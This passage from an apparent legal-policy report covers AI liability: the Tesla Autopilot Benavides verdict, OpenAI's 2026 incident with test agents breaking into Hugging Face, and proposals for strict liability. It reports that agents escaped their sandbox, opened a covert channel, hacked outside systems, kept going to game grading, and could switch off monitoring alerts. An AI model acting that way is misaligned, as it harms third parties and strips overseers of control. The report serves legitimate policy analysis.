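Tesla blamed the crash entirely on McGee. He was speeding in the dark, he had overridden the cruise control, and the car had displayed a notice that it would not brake while he pressed the accelerator. He admitted that driving safely was his job and that he would have stopped if he had been looking. Other drivers had crashed at the same junction without Autopilot, and Cummings conceded that McGee might have been on his phone anyway.

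Judge Bloom held that the driver's carelessness did not necessarily make him solely to blame, especially since he had testified that he thought Autopilot would prevent a crash, as Stempel reported. Tesla had won an earlier trial over a fatal crash in which the driver had been drinking. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, *Benavides* was the first of these cases in which the victim was a third party. Blaming the user is presumably less persuasive when the person suing is a bystander, as the victims of many agent accidents will be.

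The plaintiffs also argued that Autopilot should have braked or sounded an alarm. Tesla said that no car on sale in 2019 would have braked for a vehicle parked outside its lane, and that a more sensitive system would brake for obstacles that weren't there and cause other crashes. This would be a strong defense in a state that requires plaintiffs to identify a feasible safer design. Florida does not, so the plaintiffs only had to show that an ordinary consumer would have expected the car to warn the driver or brake.

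Tesla's publicity helped the plaintiffs here. Tesla said in a 2016 video that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. In a survey Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers thought the car could drive itself. Nothing showed that McGee had seen the video, but under this test a company that exaggerates what its product can do raises the safety standard it must meet. Developers who advertise that their agents can work unattended run the same risk.

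### The crash data that Tesla said it did not have

Within moments of the crash, the car sent Tesla data that included what its cameras had recorded. The plaintiffs began asking for this data in May 2023, and Tesla said it could not find it. In 2024 they obtained the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol and hired a hacker known as greentheonly. According to Thadani and Siddiqui in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, he found the data within minutes, along with confirmation that Tesla had received it.

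The plaintiffs asked Judge Bloom to rule against Tesla outright or to treat the defect as proven. She refused in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), because she found negligence rather than a deliberate attempt to hide evidence, and because the plaintiffs had the data well before the trial. Tesla had to pay the plaintiffs' costs. Under the European directive, a failure to disclose evidence can lead a court to presume a defect even without bad faith.

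A video reconstructed from the data showed the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian at 116 feet. At 62 mph, a car covers 170 feet in just under two seconds. A driver bending to the floor might not have reacted in time to a warning at that point, but automatic braking could have slowed the car. Tesla's lawyer told the jury that the data were "amazingly helpful" to the company because they showed that an attentive driver could have reacted.

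The dispute over the crash data probably hurt Tesla more than the data itself did. The company complained that the plaintiffs had called three witnesses solely on this subject and spoken of "consciousness of guilt" in closing, although the judge had ruled the issue irrelevant to punitive damages. A person familiar with Tesla's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the issue probably had a significant effect on the verdict. A developer that keeps logs of its agents should therefore make sure it can find them. Greentheonly says that Tesla has since tightened access to crash data, and that he could not recover it from a car that crashed today. Tesla may have done this for security, but it also leaves victims more dependent on the company. Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025) reports that one lawyer now advises owners to have their insurer hold on to a wrecked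 Tesla until they know what happened.

### What Tesla changed, and who made it change

| Date | Change | Main outside pressure |
|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | Tesla begins using cabin cameras to check attention in some newer models | Earlier NTSB recommendations; press coverage of crashes; the Benavides suit, filed in April |
| December 2023 | Tesla recalls about 2 million US cars for a software update with more prominent alerts, extra checks, and suspensions for repeated inattention | An investigation by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) |
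| 2024 | "Full Self-Driving", Tesla's more advanced system, becomes "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" | A case by California's motor vehicle department over misleading names |
| Early 2026 | Tesla stops selling Autopilot as a standard package in the US and drops the name from its California marketing | The same department's threat to suspend sales; the Miami verdict |

The recall was mostly due to NHTSA, the federal agency that can order car recalls. The agency had concluded that Autopilot's controls did not keep drivers attentive enough and that its name encouraged them to trust it too much. Tesla issued the update 20 months before the Miami verdict and less than two months after winning the drunk-driver trial, when it had little reason to fear juries. Cummings thought the new suspensions would probably have prevented McGee's crash.

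However, the recall did not restrict Autopilot to the roads specified in Tesla's manual. After noting 20 further crashes, NHTSA opened a new investigation into whether the remedy was adequate. The plaintiffs argued for a geofence more strongly than the regulator did, but a damages award does not order a company to build one. The verdict also does not identify the defect, so a manufacturer that wants to avoid a similar verdict has to guess which precaution would have been enough. The jury heard three theories about the design and one about the warnings, and Tesla argues that nobody can tell which of them the jury accepted.

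The $243 million award may also be too small to make Tesla change a popular feature. It comes to about $120 for each of the 2 million recalled cars, and a geofence might easily reduce what buyers would pay by more than that. Further verdicts would raise the amount per car. The trade publication Electrek estimated Tesla's total exposure to lawsuits at up to $14.5 billion, and that upper figure is more than $7,000 per recalled car.

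Tesla's changes to the Autopilot name were due more to California's regulator than to the verdict, though the verdict may have added some urgency. Tesla avoided a halt to its sales in California in February 2026 after it stopped using the word "Autopilot" in its marketing, according to a headline in Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

The lawsuits and the regulators also helped each other. Both of the plaintiffs' experts relied on federal safety findings. Without those findings, the case on monitoring would have rested largely on McGee's own record and the experts' opinions. Tesla's allies have responded by trying to change the law. Electrek reports that a Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make driving systems died in committee in March 2026, and that the state's attorney general has filed a brief supporting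 Tesla. NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, supports the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America*. This suggests that the technology industry expects the ruling to matter beyond cars.

### A carmaker that accepted responsibility

Mercedes-Benz took a different approach with Drive Pilot, which it began selling in Germany in 2022. The system drove the car in motorway traffic at up to 60 km/h, later 95 km/h, while the driver could watch a film. It would not switch on outside approved stretches of road or in bad weather, and a camera monitored the driver to make sure they could take over within about ten seconds. Mercedes said it would take responsibility for crashes the system caused while driving, but a driver who ignored a request to take over could still be liable.

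Mercedes could afford this promise because the system worked only in slow motorway traffic, where crashes are rare and usually minor. The limits reflected regulation as well as liability, since the international rules under which Germany approved the system initially allowed no more than 60 km/h. Drive Pilot sold poorly, and Mercedes left it out of the revised S-Class in early 2026, reportedly because of weak demand and high costs. Customers seem to have placed little value on a system that worked on so few trips, even though it was safe enough for its maker to accept liability.

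### Where the comparison with software agents fails

The Key Largo crash caused death and severe injury, which product liability plainly covers and for which juries award large damages. Many agent accidents will cause only lost money or time, and a developer that faces no product claim for those losses has less reason to act on the *Benavides* verdict. An agent that controls a warehouse's refrigeration or a hospital's pumps is much more like a car, because its failures can injure people or damage property.

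General-purpose agents also have no American regulator like NHTSA, which can investigate crashes and order recalls. NHTSA brought about the main change in how Tesla monitors drivers, so lawsuits alone would probably have a smaller or slower effect on agents.

A carmaker can list the types of road on which its system works because there are a limited number of them. Nobody can write such a list for an assistant that may book travel and then edit a company's accounts. Permissions for each task are the nearest equivalent to a geofence, but a plaintiff will have more trouble showing that a particular task was outside the agent's intended use.

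Agents are easier to stop safely, though. A car that brakes for a phantom obstacle may cause a collision, which gave Tesla a serious argument against more sensitive braking. An agent that pauses before deleting a file usually delays its user by only a few seconds, so its developer will find it harder to justify omitting the pause.

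## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face

The most serious known failure to contain AI agents happened inside a developer's own test systems, not in a product released to the public like Tesla's car in *Benavides* or the chatbots in the earlier lawsuits. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Strict product liability barely applies to what the agents did, even though OpenAI built them, set their task and chose their permissions, and no careless customer shared the blame.

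### The break-in and the delay in noticing it

The test measured how well OpenAI's models could find and exploit security flaws. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and agents that got stuck rarely gave up. They got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet, shared discoveries over a channel that OpenAI had not given them, and searched Hugging Face's servers for answers. Many already had the answer they needed but continued because they misunderstood how OpenAI would grade them.

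A research prototype did most of the damage. OpenAI (2026) said in an update to its first announcement that it had never intended to release the prototype. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to customers, also took part.

The table combines OpenAI's dates with those in Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the improvised message channel and reaching the internet against the rules |
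| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert; staff on call trace it to the test and advise that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | After the agents cause an outage, OpenAI opens a security incident, makes repairs and later resumes testing |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that AI agents have attacked it, without knowing whose they are |
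| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its involvement |

OpenAI took eight days from the start of the break-in to notice that something was wrong, and another day to work out what it was. Its staff had seen part of the problem about eight weeks earlier. Hugging Face noticed the break-in within days, with the help of AI software that sorts security alerts, but it could not tell which model the attacker was using. If OpenAI had kept quiet, Hugging Face might never have known whom to sue.

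California's lawyers say OpenAI learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI says its own alert came first. By either account, OpenAI found out at least three days after Hugging Face publicly announced the attack.

Hugging Face reported unauthorized access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials, and found no tampering with the models it hosts for the public. It had to rebuild servers, replace credentials and bring in forensic specialists. OpenAI added that the agents had run code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and copied some private test data into a public dataset. The agents also got into four accounts on other companies' services. Neither company reported any injuries or gave a dollar figure for the damage.

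### Why strict product liability barely applies

Product liability requires a sale or some other distribution, and OpenAI never distributed the prototype. A plaintiff could try to base a claim on GPT-5.6 Sol instead, but the copies that took part in the break-in were running in OpenAI's own test, without the safeguards that customers' copies have.

The new European directive would also not compensate Hugging Face, even if OpenAI had sold the agents, because Hugging Face is a company. In the United States, a business can bring a product claim, but it generally has to show damage to property other than the product. Copied data and stolen credentials do not fit that category well. Hugging Face would have a better argument if the agents had physically ruined its equipment, and a much better one if they had hurt somebody.

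Ramakrishnan lists four situations in which a powerful model could do harm without the kind of commercial distribution that product liability requires. The examples in the table are invented.

| Situation | Example | Control that product liability does not encourage |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Agents writing code for a developer's next model delete another company's backups | Isolation of the developer's research systems |
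| Stored model | Thieves copy a model that the developer has shelved and use it to attack a bank | Security around the model's files |
| Private access | A developer lends an unreleased model to a few researchers, and it escapes from their machines | Conditions on who may run the model, and where |
| Non-commercial open release | A university posts a model for anyone to download, and an agent built on it harms a stranger | Testing before release, because nobody can recall the model |

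OpenAI was using its prototype internally during the break-in and has since deactivated and encrypted it. If someone stole the stored model, product law would still barely apply to what the thief did with it.

Some of these gaps are narrower than they look, because US courts can treat free samples and leased goods as distributed. Lending a model to a prospective customer would probably count as distribution, and a free release by a company that earns money from related services might too. The gap is widest for internal use, where developers keep their most capable models. California's complaint describes the models OpenAI is developing as drastically more advanced than those on the market.

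A developer that worried only about product liability would control the agents it sold and take less care with its own experiments. OpenAI's safeguards roughly followed that pattern. The test left out instructions and automatic checks that OpenAI uses for its customers' agents. OpenAI later repeated the test with ChatGPT's instructions and software setup and found that they could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

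OpenAI had a scientific reason for removing some protections, because a model that refuses to attack anything will score badly on a test of attacks. This is a much weaker reason for going without monitoring. In chain-of-thought monitoring, a second AI system reads the reasoning that a model writes out as it works, and this need not affect the model's score. OpenAI already used such monitors on most of its internal coding agents, but not on this test. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate is probably somewhat optimistic, since OpenAI had improved the monitors with this incident in mind.

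None of this proves that liability law caused the uneven coverage, because a company that trusted its sandbox would have made the same choice under any liability rule.

### Negligence and the problem of financial loss

Negligence law does not require the company to have distributed anything, and the facts look bad for OpenAI under Judge Hand's formula. The monitors already existed, so the burden of running them on one more set of tests was probably small compared with the harm they could have prevented. The decision on 27 June to let the run continue would also be hard to defend. It was a failing by staff, which product law handles badly even when a company has sold the product. OpenAI could reply that the agents used flaws nobody knew about, in an environment it had tested. That defense is stronger for May than for July, because by then OpenAI had already found agents breaking out once.

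Hugging Face would still have trouble recovering purely financial losses. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), California's highest court refused to let businesses near a leaking gas-storage site recover lost income in negligence, because the leak had not injured anyone at those businesses or damaged their property. OpenAI could argue that Hugging Face's bills for investigators are the same kind of loss. Hugging Face would answer that it had to rebuild compromised servers, and a court would have to decide whether that counts as property damage. Some lawyers want courts to treat tests like this one as abnormally dangerous, so that plaintiffs would not have to prove carelessness.

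### Hugging Face asks for computing power instead

Hugging Face has not tested any of these arguments. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said on the day of OpenAI's announcement that he strongly believed there had been "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026) reported that he had decided not to sue for now and had asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing power. He also wanted complete records of the agents' actions. OpenAI had agreed to neither request by 27 July, according to Constantin's *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (2026).

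Delangue may have had good business reasons not to sue. The two companies were investigating the break-in together, and OpenAI had given Hugging Face access to a restricted program for security teams. A long lawsuit over an uncertain claim would have put that relationship at risk.

A victim who chooses not to sue weakens deterrence as much as one who cannot trace the accident. In the warehouse example, a strictly liable company stopped paying for monitoring once fewer than 80% of its accidents led to it paying damages. Many victims of runaway agents will be technology companies that do business with the developer or hope to, so the share that sue could easily be much lower than 80%.

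A nonprofit law group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI over the break-in on 29 September. It argued that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The group wants a court order to stop the agents from hacking again, and OpenAI calls the suit meritless (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). An advocacy group may have trouble showing that the break-in harmed it, a problem state attorneys general do not have because they can sue on behalf of the public.

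### The letter from 15 states

Fifteen attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about the break-in. They told it to preserve its records, protect employees who report unlawful or harmful conduct, and stop the kind of testing that led to the breach until it could show that such testing was safe. They also suggested that OpenAI might have broken state and federal laws, including consumer protection and data privacy laws, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

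The Pennsylvania statement says OpenAI "released" the experimental model. OpenAI says it never did. The difference would matter a great deal in a product liability case, but it matters less under the laws the letter relies on.

The attorneys general's demand that OpenAI stop testing concerns its activity level (how much it tests) and not just its care (how safely it tests). Shavell doubted that courts could judge activity levels, but the attorneys general avoid that question by asking for a halt and leaving OpenAI to prove that the tests are safe. Their letter has no legal force of its own, so OpenAI could ignore it at the risk of a lawsuit.

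### California's lawsuit

California served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September and sued on 16 November 2026. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office relies on public nuisance law and the state's Unfair Competition Law, not on product liability. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practices. Neither that law nor public nuisance law requires the state to show that OpenAI sold the agents or that they injured anyone.

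The unfair-competition claim depends partly on what OpenAI had promised. The company had assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. California alleges that it removed protections during testing, ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, and broke its own internal policies. One of those policies, the Preparedness Framework, called for continuous monitoring that OpenAI allegedly never put in place, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). As in the Florida case, a developer could reduce this kind of liability by promising less.

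OpenAI could not answer the nuisance claim that way. California argues that OpenAI's testing endangers anyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet, and that the public should not have to pay for protection against it. This is close to the economic argument for strict liability. A court may doubt that one break-in at a technology company interfered with a right shared by the whole public, which is probably why so much of the complaint covers other incidents.

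According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The agents allegedly got into databases of widely used code, informational websites, and foreign government databases containing sensitive health information. The count alone is a poor measure of the danger, since the incidents could range from a forbidden web search to a breach like the one at Hugging Face. OpenAI said in late July that it had found nothing else of that severity or scale, though its review was still under way. California says OpenAI has refused to give details of all the incidents and has answered subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages.

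The complaint also casts doubt on whether monitoring can be relied on at all. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) notes that OpenAI reported in October that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. If so, a court order requiring more monitoring might not achieve much unless the monitors ran where the agents could not reach them.

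California wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and end the alleged nuisance, to give up profits from the risky conduct, and to return money that people and organizations lost. It also wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If each of 80 losses of control counted as one violation, the penalties would be

80 × $2,500 × 2 = $400,000,

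which would not deter a company of OpenAI's size. If a court instead counted each of the roughly 17,600 actions that the agents allegedly took against Hugging Face, the total would be $88 million. California's courts decide case by case what to count. In a suit over misleading marketing of surgical mesh, they counted individual marketing communications, and Johnson & Johnson owed about $302 million. On that approach the penalties would depend more on how often OpenAI described its tests as safe than on how much harm they did.

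Profits from the tests are also hard to identify because the prototype never had a paying customer. The most important remedy is therefore the order to change practices, which could require specific containment and monitoring measures even where the expected damages would be too low to give OpenAI a financial reason to adopt them.

OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026). The company said it had published detailed reports, notified the affected organizations and strengthened its safeguards, and would continue to work with the attorney general. Tesla made a similar argument, pointing out that other carmakers also lacked geofences. OpenAI may be able to use other companies' practices to show that its testing was not unusually careless,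 but not to rebut the allegation that it misdescribed that testing.

### What OpenAI changed before any court ruled

On 21 July, the day it announced its involvement, OpenAI said it was imposing strict controls on its infrastructure "at the cost of research velocity". By 26 August it had paused a major stage of training for the latest models it planned to release. It later resumed some work but kept its largest planned training run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones. OpenAI described "significant cost and delays" to its research but gave no figure.

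The company also said it was building more isolated sandboxes and cutting riskier work off from the internet. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever it trains or tests a model that has access to tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under that rule, anyone who wanted the run to continue on 27 June would have had to show that the alarm was false.

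In Shavell's terms, the monitoring is extra care and the pause in training is a reduction in activity. Economists would expect both from a company that had become strictly liable for its experiments. But OpenAI had not become strictly liable, and no court had ruled against it on any legal theory.

### How much of this liability can explain

Strict product liability can explain almost none of OpenAI's decision to add controls, because the company had little reason to think that the rule applied. The threat of other claims may have had some influence. Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement before anyone knew who was behind it, and OpenAI's lawyers must have seen that lawsuits and investigations were likely. Still, the first controls came ten weeks before the nonprofit sued and almost four months before California did.

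OpenAI also had strong reasons of its own to contain its agents. They had caused an outage in its research systems and gained administrator access to one of its computing clusters. Unlike the company in the warehouse example, OpenAI was one of the victims, and it would have wanted to keep its agents out of its own systems even if Hugging Face had no legal rights.

Within three days of the announcement, OpenAI also came under public pressure from AI executives and researchers to explain what had happened, Forlini (2026) reported in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*. OpenAI attributes the stronger safeguards partly to the abilities of its next model, Astra, which it would have had to contain anyway. By early October, the company also faced a federal investigation and a new self-regulatory framework from the White House, Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena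 amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*.

The size of the known private claim also suggests that legal risk did not weigh heavily with OpenAI. Delangue's $100 million was an opening request, not a measure of the loss, and OpenAI could afford it. Holding up its most important training run may well have cost more. If legal risk did weigh heavily, OpenAI was more likely worried about a future accident, which might shut down a hospital and lead to claims for deaths.

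Liability better explains some of what came later. On the day California sued, OpenAI announced that four outside evaluators would monitor its systems during pre-release tests (Mills, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents*). The company must have arranged this earlier, but it already knew that the state was investigating. California judges normally grant an injunction only if the conduct is likely to continue or recur, so a defendant gains by fixing the problem before trial. A lawsuit can therefore lead to more monitoring even if it never reaches a verdict.

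Lawsuits may also make developers less open about their failures. OpenAI gave California its count of more than 80 incidents, and the state put the number near the start of its complaint. A cautious lawyer would advise the next developer to count less carefully or disclose less. Still, OpenAI published the embarrassing decision of 27 June in its technical report, even though it could expect plaintiffs to quote it. It has not given Hugging Face's chief executive everything he asked for in public, and California is suing partly over what OpenAI still withholds.

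## The proposal to treat frontier AI as an abnormally dangerous activity

Product liability barely covers what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face, and a negligence claim would depend on what the company's staff should have done. Gabriel Weil, the law professor who doubts that negligence covers a developer's decision to go ahead, wants a rule that avoids both problems. He would treat the development of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with dynamite. A victim would have to prove that the model caused the harm, but not that it was defective or that its developer was careless.

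Versions of this idea are popular among legal scholars. Ramakrishnan, who has written a long critique of it, thinks more scholars want to replace negligence with something stricter than defend negligence. *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026), which opposes strict liability for all AI harms, describes "a growing chorus" in its favor.

### Risks that no known precaution removes

Weil's (2025) main complaint about negligence in *The Case for AI Liability* is that courts ask too narrow a question. In his example of an SUV hitting a pedestrian, the court asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have done. He expects courts to treat AI the same way, checking whether a developer used well-established safety techniques but not whether it was reasonable to build such a system when so little is known about controlling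 it.

Weil's manuscript *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms* (July 2026) applies this to failures that current science can neither predict nor prevent. Weil writes, in a passage that Ramakrishnan quotes, that in those cases there is "no reasonable precaution that a court can say should have been taken". Under negligence, the victim gets nothing, and the developer has no financial reason to look for a precaution that does not exist yet. A strictly liable developer pays for the accident anyway, so it gains from anything that makes accidents rarer. Weil's examples include a different system architecture, more safety research, and longer testing before release, perhaps with wide use inside the company. Wide internal use looks less safe since the escape of July 2026.

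Weil also argues that negligence law leaves some victims uncompensated even when a precaution existed. Suppose a developer skipped a round of safety tests and its agent later hurt someone. The victim has to show that the tests would have revealed the problem and that the developer would then have fixed the agent or kept it off the market. This may be impossible with a system as opaque as a neural network. Under strict liability, the victim only has to show that the agent caused the injury.

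One of his examples is an agent whose user tells it to start a profitable internet business. The agent decides that the easiest way is to send phishing emails and steal people's identities, and it hides this well enough that a careful user would not notice. Under current Rhode Island law, the victims would have to identify a specific precaution that the developer should have taken. Senate Bill 358, which Weil helped design, would instead make the developer pay if two things were true:

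- The agent's conduct would have been a tort (a civil wrong) if a human had done it.
- Neither the user nor any company that had modified the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it.

For torts that depend on what the wrongdoer knew or intended, the court would presume that the agent had whatever state of mind the court would infer from the same behavior in a person, unless the developer rebutted the presumption. The bill is narrower than the dynamite rule because it covers only wrongful conduct, but it would make the developer of a runaway agent liable however careful the developer had been. In October 2026, Weil was still calling for changes in the law on both the conduct of AI systems and catastrophic risk (*Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, 2026).

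### Porcaro's version and a model bill

*Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) made a similar proposal eight days after OpenAI announced its role in the break-in. Keith Porcaro, who teaches law at Duke University, starts from developers' own statements that their models are getting better at breaking into computer systems and that their safeguards will always be imperfect. He argues that if some of the danger to digital infrastructure remains whatever anyone does, the usual reason for strict liability applies. Strict liability would also spare judges and juries from deciphering cutting-edge research to decide what reasonable care was.

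The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, published a model bill the same month. The table compares the three proposals.

| | Weil | Porcaro | Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm covered | Harm from training or deploying advanced AI | Harm from testing or using an advanced model | At least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage, or major disruption of critical infrastructure |
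| Who pays | Mainly the developer | The company hosting the model and its user, either of whom may owe the whole sum | Frontier developers only |
| Added deterrent | Punitive damages for near misses; compulsory insurance | None specified | Civil penalties sought by attorneys general |

Porcaro calls the OpenAI break-in a perfect example, but he also says the company tested its model with few safeguards. That is evidence of carelessness, which negligence law already covers. An escape from a closely monitored environment would support his case better, because it would show that the danger remains even with reasonable care. OpenAI's October report that its internal agents could switch off monitoring is probably stronger evidence than the break-in.

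### Whether the legal category fits

US courts consult the *Restatement* to decide which activities are abnormally dangerous. Its second edition lists six factors, including how common the activity is and how valuable it is to the community. A 2010 volume of the third edition is stricter and excludes any activity in common usage. Ramakrishnan argues that dangerous capabilities will soon spread to many developers, including foreign ones, and that developing models with these capabilities will then be hard to call uncommon.

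Supporters of Weil's proposal can answer that although people commonly use AI, very few companies train frontier models. This may not be enough, because the third edition's commentary treats electric wires and gas mains as common even where a single company runs them. Ramakrishnan also objects that courts generally apply the rule to those who use a dangerous thing, not to those who sell it. For example, a gun manufacturer is not strictly liable under this rule when a customer shoots somebody.

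Both objections are weaker when a developer runs dangerous tests on its own machines, because few organizations let unreleased agents practice hacking, and those that do are carrying on the activity themselves. The abnormally dangerous category therefore fits escapes from tests better than it fits the sale of models. Product liability also has its widest gap in covering these escapes.

However, the rule traditionally covers physical injury and property damage, as Porcaro acknowledges, and may not cover stolen data or the cost of investigating a break-in. He thinks courts could extend the rule, especially when a cyberattack causes physical harm, and that state legislatures could easily adopt it. A legislature can also ignore the common-usage test, as the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) does by declaring frontier development ultrahazardous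 when it leads to a catastrophe.

### Benefits that developers cannot charge for

Ramakrishnan's main objection would apply even if every legislature passed such a law. A strictly liable developer pays for all the harm its model causes but earns only part of the value the model creates. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model answers a million questions a year about safe doses of a painkiller. The answers are worth $5 million to users and their families but bring the developer only $200,000 in extra revenue. A few people use the information to hurt themselves, causing an expected loss of $1 million. Society gains $4 million from the answers, but a strictly liable developer loses $800,000 by providing them, so it trains the model to refuse. Under negligence, the developer owes nothing if a court agrees that answering was reasonable.

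Weil, like Shavell, replies that the government should subsidize beneficial AI and leave liability strict. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy would not change the developer's decision. A developer with a $10 million grant would still save $800,000 by refusing the painkiller questions. Only a subsidy for answering those questions would change the decision, and no government could run such a scheme for everything a general-purpose model does.

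A better reply is that the rule need not cover painkillers. The Future of Life Institute's bill applies only to catastrophes, and a version of Weil's proposal that Ramakrishnan considers would cover only abnormally dangerous capabilities. The objection then matters mostly for capabilities that help both attackers and defenders, such as finding flaws in software. Legal Theory Blog's *Gans on Liability and Pricing of Dual-Use AI* (2026) summarizes economist Joshua Gans's model of this case. In the model, if liability raises the price of AI for both attackers and defenders, both spend less and attacks succeed about as often, which saves resources. But compensation gives victims less reason to defend themselves, which helps attackers, and the higher price shuts out some productive users. Gans finds that when one company controls the market, access for cybersecurity is fixed, and the service is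 worth having, partial liability can be justified but full liability never is.

The argument about lost benefits is much weaker for containment. The public gains a lot from an agent that can find software flaws, but almost nothing from an agent that can reach the internet during a test meant to run offline. If strict liability led a developer to seal its sandbox and monitor its agents, outsiders would lose very little, apart from any benefits delayed by slower research.

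### Where to draw the line between capabilities

If only abnormally dangerous capabilities carry strict liability, a court has to decide which ones qualify. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a model that can carry out a long cyberattack on critical infrastructure by itself. Even if that capability qualifies, a court would still have to classify the ability to find flaws in sophisticated code, and then in simple code. In his view, the only real difference between these abilities is how much harm to expect from each, which a negligence court considers anyway.

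The Future of Life Institute avoids the problem by basing liability on the size of the disaster and of the model. Its bill covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and powerful enough to cause catastrophic harm. A court can count the deaths without classifying any capability. But a developer whose agent destroys $900 million of property in a year falls under the older rules, while one whose agent destroys $1 billion is strictly liable for all the damage. A company could also train a dangerous model with computing power just below the threshold. The thresholds are still easier to apply than a list of capabilities, and developers know in advance whether their models exceed the computing threshold.

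### Whether negligence can condemn a release

Ramakrishnan denies that courts can look only at precautions. Besides the drug case he cites against Weil, he quotes Lord Reid in *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), a House of Lords case about a woman hit by a cricket ball. Lord Reid said that if cricket could not be played on a ground without substantial risk, it should not be played there at all. Ramakrishnan adds that he has found no AI developer arguing in court that its model's harmful behavior was impossible to predict or prevent, a defense he thinks would invite punitive damages. Developers instead claim to have taken reasonable precautions.

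The best reply to Ramakrishnan is in a passage of the *Restatement* that he cites himself. Under it, when a plaintiff claims that merely making a product was negligent, a judge may consider wider social concerns and rule that the manufacturer owed no duty. Ramakrishnan expects few judges to do this for dangerous AI, because society tolerates unnecessary car trips but not the release of a system that its maker cannot control. His prediction seems likely to hold after a shocking accident. But it is untested, and a developer that expects courts to find no duty may spend less on containment in the meantime.

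### Letting a clear malfunction reach the jury

Ramakrishnan accepts that victims may have trouble proving carelessness. Lawsuits are expensive, and many experts who could explain an AI company's mistakes have worked for such a company or depend on one for access to its models. He proposes a "behavioral malfunction doctrine" within negligence law. A victim who shows that an agent behaved in a clearly flawed way could take the case to a jury, which could infer carelessness from the behavior alone but would not have to. A stronger version would require the developer to prove that it had been careful.

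Courts already allow similar inferences under the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". If a barrel of flour falls from a warehouse window onto a passer-by, the jury may conclude that somebody inside was careless.

Ramakrishnan suggests several definitions of a malfunction, including an act that would be a serious tort or crime if a human did it, and a violation of a clear safety expectation of users or third parties. The agent in the Australian gym case probably malfunctioned under the second definition. A medical chatbot malfunctions if it invents plainly false information, but not if it suggests a plausible diagnosis that turns out to be wrong.

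Ramakrishnan's rule is close to Weil's Rhode Island bill, which also compares the agent's conduct with a human's. The bill makes a developer pay for wrongful conduct that nobody else intended or could have foreseen, whereas under Ramakrishnan's rule the developer can still defend itself by persuading the jury that it contained and monitored the agent properly. Developers therefore have a reason under Weil's bill to do anything that reduces accidents, including taking precautions that no jury would understand, while Ramakrishnan's rule favors precautions they can demonstrate to a jury.

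Geistfeld (2026), in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, warns that malfunction rules can penalize AI safety measures. Under the existing rule in product law, a product malfunctions when it departs from what its maker evidently intended. The makers of AI safety measures tend to intend outcomes, such as filtering out all harmful content, so every failure of the filter counts as a malfunction, however good the filter is. Geistfeld calls the result a "perfection tax" on safety measures. A developer that adds a monitor to pause an agent before it deletes anything could be liable whenever the monitor misses a deletion, while a rival with no monitor would not face this liability because it never promised to catch deletions.

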